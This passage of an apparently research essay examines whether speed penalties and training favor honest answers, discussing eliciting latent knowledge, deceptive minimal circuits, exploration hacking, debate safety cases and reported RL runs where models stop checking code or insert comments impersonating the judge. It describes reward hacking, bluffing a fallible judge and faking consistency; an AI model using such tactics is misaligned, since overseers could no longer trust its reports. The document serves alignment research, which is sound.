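Reinforcement learning offers other options. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes several, including TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, errors and admissions of ignorance. It notes that the reported gains are hard to compare because the data, training settings and the model that checks the answers differ. Damani and colleagues instead reward accuracy and calibration together, so the model still has to attempt an answer and state its confidence.

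One objection to rewarding abstention is that a model that has learned to decline difficult questions may stop attempting them, and then it gets no practice at reasoning about them or judging its chances of getting them right. A developer who rewards "I don't know" too early could therefore get a model that responds to hard questions honestly and with little computation but never learns to answer them.

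## Whether training makes dishonesty cheaper too

Training can shorten any reasoning that a model repeats often, honest or not. A model that can learn to skip 10,000 tokens of code review can perhaps also learn to skip the work of inventing a convincing story about a review that never took place. The amortization argument's third premise is that training helps honesty more than dishonesty. Most of the work relevant to this premise is theoretical, though there are some experiments in which people practiced lying.

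### The gap before and after training

Let $C_H$ and $C_D$ be the inference costs of the honest and dishonest strategies before training, and $C_H'$ and $C_D'$ their costs afterward, all at the same reward from the judge. The cost gap then changes by

$$G' - G = (C_D - C_D') - (C_H - C_H').$$

The first bracket is the number of tokens that training saves the dishonest strategy, and the second is the number it saves the honest one. The gap shrinks only if the second number is larger.

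In the payroll example, training can't shorten the dishonest answer much, because an 80-token assurance is already about as short as it can be and still pass for an answer. But if the judge asks which tests the model ran and what they showed, a bluffing model may need 8,000 tokens to make up a plausible test record. If the judge also compares the record with the code, the bluff may take 12,000 tokens, which is more than the honest review. Training could shorten either bluff. The table uses invented figures to show four possible outcomes.

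| Outcome of training | Honest cost | Dishonest cost | Cost gap | Honest program's weight under the speed prior, relative to an equally long dishonest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty is already at its floor | 10,000 → 100 | 80 → 80 | 9,920 → 20 | 1/125 → 4/5 |
| Both fall by 99 percent | 10,000 → 100 | 8,000 → 80 | 2,000 → 20 | 4/5 → 4/5 |
| Both fall by 7,920 tokens | 10,000 → 2,080 | 8,000 → 80 | 2,000 → 2,000 | 4/5 → 1/26 |
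| Dishonesty falls further | 10,000 → 3,200 | 12,000 → 80 | −2,000 → 3,120 | 6/5 → 1/40 |

If training shortens honest and dishonest reasoning equally, the effect on honesty depends on the kind of speed penalty. A length penalty depends on the difference in tokens, so cutting both strategies by 99 percent removes nearly all of the incentive to bluff. The speed prior depends on the ratio, which that cut leaves unchanged. If both strategies instead save the same number of tokens, the difference stays the same but the ratio grows, so the length penalty favors dishonesty as much as before and the speed prior favors it more.

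The bottom row is the most worrying. Before training, the honest answer takes less computation, so a developer who checked then would conclude that pressure for speed encourages honesty. Training makes the dishonest answer the faster one, so the same pressure then encourages dishonesty.

Training can also favor dishonesty without shortening the bluff, by making it more persuasive. Under the earlier length penalty, with $\gamma = 0.00001$, an honest answer of 10,000 tokens that the judge always approves earns 0.90, and an 80-token bluff that the judge approves 85 percent of the time earns about 0.85. If training halves the length of the honest answer, its reward rises to 0.95. But if the same training raises the bluff's approval rate to 97 percent, the bluff earns about 0.97 and becomes the better policy.

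### An honest reporter and one that simulates the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) probably give the most careful comparison of how much computation honest and dishonest answers take, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow how all the machinery works together. A learned predictor uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will record next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people rate highly.

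Some highly rated plans may leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or put a screen showing the diamond in place in front of the camera. The predicted footage looks fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. The developer therefore adds a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developer trains the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

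Two very different reporters would get every training question right. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's internal state that concerns the diamond and puts it into human terms. This strategy is honest, since it reports what the system's own best computation supports. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Its strategy is dishonest because it will answer that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so, even if the predictor has already calculated that a robber takes it.

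The two reporters give different answers only on scenes that would fool people, and the training set leaves those scenes out. If the labelers ever make a mistake on a training scene, the simulator scores better than the other reporter because it reproduces the mistake.

To compare how much computation honest and dishonest answers take, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack." The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what occupies it. Translation then means going through the points, finding the diamond and looking up which human category its point belongs to.

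Their method is a game in which one side proposes a way to train an honest reporter and the other looks for a coherent situation where that training would fail. A counterexample shows that the training could fail, but not that it is likely to fail with the networks developers actually train.

### Penalizing computation time

One proposal is a speed penalty on the reporter. Since the translator and the simulator answer the training questions equally well, training should select whichever uses less computation. At first glance this favors honesty, because the simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole picture of the scene to answer a single question, while the translator only has to look something up.

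Honest translation may take more computation as the predictor grows, but simulating a person need not, because the person stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator has to read one in every million of the predictor's variables, and that simulating a person takes a billion steps. With $10^{13}$ variables, translation takes 10 million steps, a hundredth as many as simulation, but with $10^{17}$ variables it takes 100 billion, a hundred times as many.

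Christiano and colleagues reply that the honest translator has an advantage, because it can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This is a kind of amortization within a single question, since the system does the work once and uses it for both the prediction and the answer. A simulator that infers as well as it can will use more computation on hard scenes, up to whatever is available. A larger AI does more inference, which leaves more for the translator to reuse, so the advantage could grow as translation takes more computation. Reuse can also make the translator a shorter program, but the reduction in length can't exceed the size of the human's model, while the reduction in computation time has no such limit.

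The advantage disappears if the training scenes are too easy. Some inference problems are practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the translator couldn't solve those either. Honest answers have an advantage only on scenes that are hard to work out from the footage but that the predictor has worked out, and whose answers the human labelers know. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly designed data set might contain enough of these scenes, and they found this counterexample less discouraging than the ones they had given to earlier proposals.

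They also give an example with explicit rules, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People therefore think in terms of objects, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally. To check whether an object is present, the translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so doubling the pattern doubles the work. The simulator reasons about objects and block totals, and its work grows more slowly, so for large enough objects, honesty takes more computation. This result assumes that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger. If they didn't, the simulator would have more to process and might lose its advantage.

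### Charging the reporter for the predictor's work

A refinement also penalizes the reporter for whatever part of the predictor's calculation it relies on. If the predictor works through events in order, it computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the camera prediction, because the robber's fake screen might rip later and reveal the theft.

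But what a person will believe can also become clear before the truth does. Christiano and colleagues imagine a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter does much the same work as an honest one on most questions and takes a dishonest shortcut on the rest. A payroll reviewer might do the same by reading the code carefully only until it is clear that the judge won't ask about the remaining files.

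Another proposal makes dishonesty harder by comparing answers across many scenes. Suppose an innocent-looking action makes undetectable tampering much more likely, and the predictor's calculations reflect this but people don't know about it. The diamond then appears safe in 50 percent of the cases where the action occurs, 49 percent because of tampering and 1 percent because the defense worked. A simulator, reasoning as a person would, treats tampering and a successful defense as about equally likely explanations. It reports each in about 25 percent of cases and hardly ever reports both. Over many scenes, its answers show a strong negative correlation between the two that the translator's answers lack. A developer could penalize that correlation.

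A dishonest reporter could still learn to fake consistency. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth without any help from training. Cheating also might not need much computation. The reporter has to find out where people's expectations are wrong, but it could find many of these errors with a model only slightly better than a person's, instead of running the full predictor many times. If a person's model has size $N$, this intermediate model has size $2N$, and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, a million runs of the intermediate model take about 1/500,000 of the computation of one pass through the predictor, assuming computation is proportional to size. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check might give honesty a large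 computational advantage.

### What the prize entries added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where the three did this work, offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Each winning entry overcame every counterexample the center had listed by then. The center then described a new counterexample for each family of winning ideas.

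Many of these replies assume that simulating a person can be much simpler and faster than translating, which the amortization argument needs to disprove. For example, several entrants noticed that the translator gives different answers for two worlds that look identical on camera, while the simulator gives the same answer for both. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary. A simulator can earn this reward with little extra computation by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage, so if simulation was already faster than translation, it remains faster.

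Another proposal is meant to make honesty save computation. The predictor translates its state into human terms and passes it to a second AI that is very good at reasoning within the human's model. If the translation is honest, the second AI can take over some of the predictor's work. If the translation only simulates what people would believe, the predictor gets nothing useful back. But the Alignment Research Center points out that the predictor could get this help without being honest. It could describe an imaginary scene, almost unrelated to the real vault, that contains a computer whose output matters greatly. The second AI would then carry out that computer's calculation.

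The reply to proposals for AI assistants is more encouraging for honesty. The organization already uses "human" to mean people with AI help, who in turn train better AI helpers, and so on. It concedes that simulating such a judge may be too slow or too complicated to be attractive, or that the judge may get every answer right. Improving the judge can therefore make dishonesty slower or more complicated, even if honest work takes as much effort as before. The developer would still have to show that the training questions make this added difficulty matter.

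Real systems may also mix the two strategies. The Alignment Research Center, discussing how a model might compress the predictor's state, expects the best method to resemble translation in some places and imitation of people in others. Averaging the compute each strategy needs could then hide that a model is honest only where honesty takes little compute.

### Why tricks aimed at a fixed judge might transfer

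*Eliciting latent knowledge* compares the computation needed at the moment of answering, for predictors of different sizes. Its central asymmetry, that the judge stays the same across questions while the facts change, also matters for what training can compile. If a model has learned that the payroll judge never runs the code, trusts precise numbers and likes a short list of tested cases, it can use this knowledge on any program, but to review a program honestly it has to examine that particular program.

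We can split the tokens each strategy uses into a part that training on other questions can eliminate and a part that the model has to compute afresh. Suppose an elaborate bluff takes 8,000 tokens, with 7,920 spent working out what this judge will accept and 80 spent applying it. Suppose honest review takes 10,000 tokens, with 6,800 spent on general knowledge about payroll code and 3,200 on tracing this program. If training eliminates everything that carries over between questions, the bluff falls to 80 tokens and the honest answer to 3,200. The gap grows from 2,000 tokens to 3,120, even though training saves the honest strategy 6,800 tokens.

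This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The closest support in Christiano and colleagues is their observation that looking consistent depends mostly on the human's model, so the effort it takes may not grow with the predictor. There are also good reasons to doubt that the split is so uneven, because honest work has many regularities too. The chess networks learned to evaluate positions they had never seen, and models trained on Wikipedia checks made fewer false claims about new people. Llama-2-70B-chat learned to resist biased prompts without a separate rewriting step, which reduced the computation needed for an honest answer and gave no obvious help to a dishonest one.

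The argument also weakens if the judge changes. A developer can rotate judges, retrain them on bluffs they have missed, or check a random sample of answers with a resource-intensive method that the model can't anticipate. These changes make tricks that worked on the old judge less useful without making true answers less useful. Some judges, such as one who runs the payroll program against last year's records, also force a dishonest model to do new work for each program.

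An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train one model to win the approval of a fallible judge and another to match a reliable answer key, then test both on subjects neither had trained on, with the same token limits. If the judge's approval of the first model's false answers fell as sharply on the new subjects as the second model's accuracy, tricks would transfer no better than honest skill. If approval held up while accuracy fell, the third premise would be doubtful. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar judge would show how much of the approval depended on the first model's familiarity with the original judge.

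### When deception starts out more expensive

A speed penalty may still discourage a model from planning to deceive its developers, because the planning takes extra computation, as *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent one route to deception, in which training favors a model with a bad objective because that objective is simple. It sets aside another route, in which a model picks up a bad objective early in training and then protects it.

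Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) examines the extreme version of this hope, a conjecture by Christiano that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. Hubinger measures speed by the size of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and argues as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that does well on average first searches for a good policy and then runs it. Each task might be to classify an image using a different set of labeled examples.
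2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which starts at random in one of the originals and never moves to another.
4. A circuit does well on the combined task exactly when it does well on average across the originals, so the smallest circuit is the same as before. When it faces the bad task, it finds and runs the deceptive policy.

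There is then a single task whose smallest successful circuit is deceptive. The speed penalty fails here because it applies to the whole circuit, including the search. A quick search returns a policy that is easy to find, which may not be the fastest one. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this the biggest obstacle to an effective speed prior.

The construction shows only that the conclusion follows if the first two assumptions are true. One commenter doubted the first, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier directly, but that a directly written one would be faster. The smallest circuit should therefore contain the finished policy and skip the search. Hubinger replied that storing a separate solution for every task eventually takes more gates than learning does. He found it hard to imagine anything much better than a general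 search method for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, for example. The commenter accepted that a giant lookup table would do worse than search, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to do better.

Another commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit performs search. The same steps would work for any property of a policy. The result therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for some set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for some single task can be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general and explained that the story about search is meant to make the assumptions plausible.

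The objection about finished policies is close to the amortization argument. If training compiles good policies into the weights, the model needs to search less when it runs, and Hubinger's route to deception becomes less likely. But training can also compile deceptive planning. A model that once had to reason about how to behave well under supervision might learn to do so without that reasoning, and a speed penalty would no longer catch the extra steps. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues distilled deceptive reasoning into the weights of language models. A speed prior is therefore most useful against deception that the model still has to work out each time.

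### Practice at lying in people

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies covering 3,307 participants and found that lies took about one standard deviation longer. Psychologists disagree about whether practice reduces this difference.

In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) asked 42 students yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day. The color of the answer labels told them whether to lie. During a training phase, one group lied on 75 percent of the questions that called for a truth or a lie, one on half and one on 25 percent. On a set of questions that all three groups answered with equal numbers of lies and truths, lying took 53 milliseconds longer than telling the truth for the frequent liars, 145 for the middle group and 239 for those who mostly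 told the truth. When everyone went back to lying half the time, the groups no longer differed on these questions, but they still differed on the questions that had been used to add the extra lies or truths.

Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, had people pretend that their own name, birth date and hometown belonged to someone else. Sixteen of them saw their results, were told to lie faster and then practiced for 360 trials. Another sixteen got the same feedback and instructions but no practice. Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, had one group spend the time between two lying tests pressing the left key for objects on the right and the right key for objects on the left, which requires suppressing an automatic response. Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel (2026), in *Inhibition and cognitive workload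 during deception about planned behavior*, asked 114 people to lie and tell the truth about their life plans, and then to do both again. The table gives the extra time lying took in these experiments.

| Experiment and group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, feedback, instructions and practice | 109 ms | 16 ms |
| Hu and colleagues, feedback and instructions only | 112 ms | 63 ms |
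| Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012), frequent liars, questions they always lied about in training | 111 ms | 24 ms |
| Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012), frequent liars, other questions | 222 ms | 180 ms |
| Mazzuca and colleagues, reversed key presses | 584 ms | 392 ms |
| Mazzuca and colleagues, no training | 539 ms | 418 ms |
| Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues, one repetition | 317 ms | 238 ms |

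Lies sped up more than truths in every row of the table, but the reasons vary. Instructions alone account for roughly half of the improvement Hu and colleagues found with practice. In the key-pressing experiment, the untrained group also improved, though the improvement was not statistically significant, so there is only weak evidence that a general skill of suppressing responses carries over to lying. In the 2026 experiment, lying also added fewer errors after repetition, but Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues found no significant change in the difference between lies and truths in an electrical brain signal associated with conflict between responses. *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials* (2024) reports that lies remained slower throughout its experiment, with no systematic change over time.

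Some of the 2012 result may come from task switching. People who lie most of the time usually have to switch when they tell the truth, and switching slows them down. In *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) tested 121 students and held the number of switches constant. Lying still raised the error rate less among frequent liars (1.5 percentage points) than among people who mostly told the truth (7.2 points), but the extra time it took no longer differed significantly between the groups.

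These people could recall the truth immediately, and lying was slower because they had to suppress it. They resemble the deceptive planner more than the payroll bluffer, who never works out the truth. For the planner's kind of dishonesty, the experiments make it plausible that practice can remove much of lying's initial disadvantage. They give less support to the claim that practice makes dishonesty easier in general, because the clearest lasting gains were on lies that people had already told many times. But the participants only had to press the right key, and nobody judged whether they were convincing, so they had no chance to learn tricks that might carry over from one question to the next.

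## Whether training favors honesty while honesty is still expensive

With practice, honest answers can take less computation, but only if the model keeps giving them. Under a speed penalty, training must therefore continue to favor the honest strategy while it is still slow, even if that strategy would eventually take no more computation than a dishonest one.

Suppose a strategy's score is its reward from the judge minus 0.01 times the compute it uses at inference, in arbitrary units. The table gives invented figures for a case where practice cuts the compute needed for honesty to a tenth.

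| Strategy | Reward | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, before practice | 0.9 | 100 | −0.1 |
| Honest, after practice | 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Dishonest | 0.7 | 10 | 0.6 |

The best outcome is practiced honesty, at 0.8. But reinforcement learning compares answers by what they score now. The model tries several answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If $p$ is the share of honest answers, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, and $S_H$ and $S_D$ the two scores, the average score changes with $\ell$ at the rate

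$$\frac{d\bar{S}}{d\ell} = p(1-p)\,(S_H - S_D).$$

At the start, $S_H - S_D$ is −0.7, so each update makes honest answers rarer. $S_H$ equals $S_D$ when the cost of honesty falls to 30, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose each thousand honest answers lower the cost by 10, so that reaching 30 takes 7,000 of them. If the model starts honest half the time and that share halves with every thousand questions, it will give fewer than 1,000 honest answers in total (500 + 250 + 125 and so on), and the cost will never fall below 90.

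The factor $p(1-p)$ makes honesty hard to recover once it is rare. If honesty became easy for some other reason when only one answer in a thousand was honest, training would favor it about 250 times more weakly than if half the answers were honest.

A better judge wouldn't solve this problem. Even if the judge never approved a dishonest answer, dishonesty would score 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, exactly as much as unpracticed honesty. A weaker penalty would. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$ and honesty costs $C$, honesty is ahead whenever

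$$\lambda < \frac{0.2}{C - 10}.$$

The limit on the penalty is about 0.002 at a cost of 100, 0.005 at a cost of 50, and 0.02 at a cost of 20. A developer could therefore start with a small penalty and raise it as the cost of honest answers falls.

The example is deliberately pessimistic. It gives the model only two strategies, while a real model could check half of the payroll code, and that might already increase its reward. The model might also practice elsewhere, for instance on questions with a reliable answer key and no speed penalty.

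### Models that stop checking

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a real training run. The task was much like the payroll example. The model read a programming problem and a proposed solution, could run its own tests, and decided whether the solution was correct. In this diagnostic run, the reward depended only on the verdict. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, while the reward rose. About 85 percent of the training programs were faulty, so the model could do well by calling every program faulty. Its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent. The reward had no length penalty, although attempts that ran out of tokens earned nothing.

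Deng and colleagues then moved most of the reward from the verdict to the evidence. A correct verdict of "faulty" earns only 0.05 out of 1 by itself, while an input that makes the program fail earns 0.75. Training with this reward raised the share of faulty programs for which the model found such an input from 40.6 to 62.7 percent. But a correct verdict that a program works still earns the full reward without evidence, because failing to find a bug doesn't prove there is none. The payroll bluff is also an assurance, given without evidence, that a program works.

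An explicit length penalty can have a faster effect. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, reports that after 10 training steps with a length penalty, the model stopped writing reasoning and its reward collapsed. *DLER* (2025) found that early in training with a length limit, about half of the questions earned no reward on any of 16 attempts. When all attempts at a question earn the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce, so the model learns mostly from questions it can already answer briefly.

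### Early and late length penalties

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of the same penalty at two points in training. Small networks had to tell whether a 15-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. A tenth of the initial training examples worked through every bit, another tenth skipped every other step, and the rest gave only the answer. The networks learned the full working first and the abbreviated working later, but their direct answers remained guesses.

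The team then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus $0.4\,L/15$ for a response of $L$ tokens. The network became accurate and brief when this phase began after 50,000 steps of the earlier training. Training with the same penalty failed from an earlier checkpoint. A network that started after only 5,000 steps learned the task without the penalty, but it wrote out nearly everything.

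By the formula, a correct answer earns about 0.6 with full working and 0.79 with abbreviated working, while a guess earns 0.47 on average, so the failure did not happen simply because guesses scored better. Tsilivis and colleagues think it happened because the network had not yet learned the abbreviated working. An early penalty can apparently derail training even when the slow method still scores higher on average than guessing.

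Several methods therefore delay the penalty. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) switches it on only after accuracy passes a threshold and strengthens it as accuracy rises further. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) rewards length until accuracy on validation questions stabilizes, then penalizes it. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes related methods, including one that turns the penalty off whenever accuracy drops.

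Delaying the length penalty also has drawbacks. When Deng, Li and colleagues trained their program checker without one, its median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps, and the share of attempts they had to abort, nearly always for taking too long, rose from 13.6 to 26.6 percent. This growth casts doubt on the toy example's assumption that honest reasoning takes fewer tokens with practice. If honest reasoning gets longer when nothing discourages length, a penalty introduced later will count against it at least as heavily.

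They also tried a length penalty at every step. It applied only to unusually long successful attempts, on problems where at least a quarter of the attempts shared the top reward. Shortening the median response from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens did no harm, but by 12,900 tokens the success rate at finding failing inputs had fallen from 62.3 to 59.1 percent. They settled on alternating periods with and without the penalty.

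It is also hard to know when accuracy has stopped improving. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), training models on math problems with budgets above 256 tokens did not improve their accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, but their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds kept improving as the training budget grew. This held even when every model could write 4,096 tokens during the test. A developer who measured accuracy only on familiar kinds of questions would introduce the penalty too early.

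All of these schedules require an answer key. With only a fallible judge, the developer measures approval instead of accuracy, and approval also rises when the model learns to fool the judge. If the judge approves bluffs as often as honest answers, training without a penalty does not favor honesty, so delaying the penalty achieves little.

### Starting from honest examples

Distillation could let a model skip the phase in which honest answers take a lot of computation. If the developer first trains it on a slow system's honest answers until it can answer honestly with 20 units of computation, honest answers will score 0.7 and dishonest ones 0.6 when the penalty begins, so training will reinforce honesty. If the developer stops at 40 units, honest answers will score only 0.5, and the penalty will gradually undo the distillation.

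Worked examples may not need to be common. For a simplified model of the bit-counting task, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning succeeds efficiently unless the share of worked examples shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. In the simplest version, the model answers many questions and then trains only on its correct answers. Worked answers are always right and guesses are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds that an answer is worked. If one answer in ten is worked at the start, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9, so most answers are worked after four rounds.

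This relies on a checker that rejects wrong guesses and on no penalty for slower answers. If a judge approves every worked answer and 95 percent of bluffs, the odds of a worked answer rise by only about 5 percent per round, and worked answers take 43 rounds instead of four to become the majority. Even a mild length penalty could cancel out an advantage that small.

Examples can also restore behavior that a model no longer produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid certain successful behaviors, and found that reinforcement learning could not restore those behaviors but supervised examples quickly did. To get such examples of honesty, the developer needs a slow system that is already honest, and has to spend compute generating its answers.

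### Guaranteeing exploration

A developer could instead make the model keep trying honest answers. If the model in the toy example had to be honest on one question in ten, it would complete its 7,000 honest answers after 70,000 questions. Those answers would score 2,450 points less in total than dishonest ones. Once honesty was fully practiced, each honest answer would score 0.2 points more than a dishonest one, which would eventually make up the loss. Accepting the early loss is reasonable, but ordinary gradient training doesn't lead to this, because each update depends only on current scores.

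The UK AI Security Institute has examined what debate training would need to guarantee. Developers write a safety case to set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause unacceptable harm where they plan to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They assume that debate training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy. They break this assumption into three claims:

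1. Suitable debaters exist, and the one who checks an argument needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than the one who makes it.
2. Training has settled into a local equilibrium. Diminishing returns from further training would be evidence for this.
3. That local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

The dishonest end state of the toy example would pass the second test, because the score has leveled off and no small change improves it. It would fail the third, because a policy of practiced honesty would score higher. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their third claim is weak. Debate isn't one of the simple games whose equilibria a computer can find in linear time. Training might take too long, for example because a model struggles to turn knowledge it holds as heuristics into step-by-step arguments. Training might also stop at a local optimum, and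 Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that it won't.

Buhl and colleagues guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids some strategies so that training won't reinforce them. To rule this out, the safety case requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't missing high rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap. Their ideas include training a second model to predict the returns from further exploration, taking the best of many samples from a trusted model, and training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't avoiding better strategies.

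The toy model gets stuck without any such intent, and some of these checks could miss it. Sampling many answers would not reveal that honest answers eventually score better, because every honest answer scores −0.1 at first. A useful guarantee would have to be based on an estimate of how honest answers would score after thousands more attempts.

### Learning to debate before an unknown judge

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop this assumption and treat debate as online learning, in which a learner faces one question after another and counts its mistakes. Each round goes as follows:

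1. A question arrives, and a proposer gives a yes-or-no answer.
2. The proposer and a responder exchange arguments.
3. The judge announces a verdict. The true answer stays hidden.

The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is false, whatever the verdict.

One of their examples closely resembles the toy case. The same question comes up every round, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. The decisive argument makes the true answer win against any reply. After the indecisive one, the judge adopts whichever answer the responder supports. The proposer keeps the same answer and argument until it loses. If the responder always supports the proposer's answer, a proposer that starts with the false answer and the indecisive argument never loses, so it never tries the true answer. It starts this way a quarter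 of the time, so over $T$ rounds it makes at least $T/4$ mistakes on average. If the responder always argues the other side, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

A careless responder does as well as any other when strategies are judged by their worst-case number of losses, because a proposer with decisive arguments always wins. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses the responder could have avoided, which they call regret. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most the two debaters' combined regret.

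Even with this objective, debaters who oppose each other may fail to learn. In another example, the true answer to every question but one is "no," under every judge the debaters might face. But the argument that will secure that verdict varies from question to question, so experience with one question doesn't help with the next. Debaters who minimize their own worst-case regret can make mistakes in half of all rounds, with no improvement over time. Cooperative debaters, who share the goal of answering correctly, make at most one mistake. But the theory assumes they have that goal, whereas a developer uses debate because the models may not have it.

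The paper also considers a judge who is sometimes wrong. Let $d$ be the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic cooperative learner can guarantee when all verdicts are right. For every $d$ there is a set of possible judges for which $k$ wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes. A randomized cooperative strategy makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. If $d$ is 10 and the judge errs in 1 percent of rounds, the learner's error rate could be around 10 percent, ignoring constant factors. These are worst cases, and real judges may be easier to learn from. The theory also counts only mistakes, not computation, so a speed penalty would be a further difficulty.

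### Debate training in practice

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this kind of training on a capable language model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as the judge. A single model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style math problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the baseline, the judge evaluated Alice's solution without Bob's criticism. The team used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

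| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone with the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate between Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Reward from the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, but accuracy stayed near that peak after leveling off about 40 percent of the way through training. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, Alice had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90 percent of solutions. The stability under debate matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run.

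Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training play each other, and neither was clearly improving after about 40 percent of the steps. That is consistent with a local equilibrium, but the policy wasn't the best available, since training on the true answers reached a higher accuracy. The team doesn't know why debate fell short of it.

In another test, a prompt instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, with or without Bob. A model that starts out dishonest can therefore learn to answer correctly, at least when correct answers get more reward from the start and the dishonesty comes only from a prompt. The toy case differs because honesty gets less reward until the model has practiced it.

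When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, the drop in performance from training problems to held-out problems was much larger for the model rewarded by the true answers than for the one rewarded by the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning correct mathematics, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem. All the problems came from the same collection, so this doesn't show that tricks for convincing the judge would work in other subjects.

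Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. The team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. They also limited Bob's critiques to 150 words because in early trials Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The limit discouraged this dishonest strategy, but it also left less room to explain a subtle error.

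Kenton and colleagues don't report how much computation each role used. The word limit applied only to what Bob showed the judge, and neither role was penalized for using more hidden reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show whether correct solutions took more computation than wrong ones that fooled the judge, or whether Alice would have kept solving the problems under a speed penalty.

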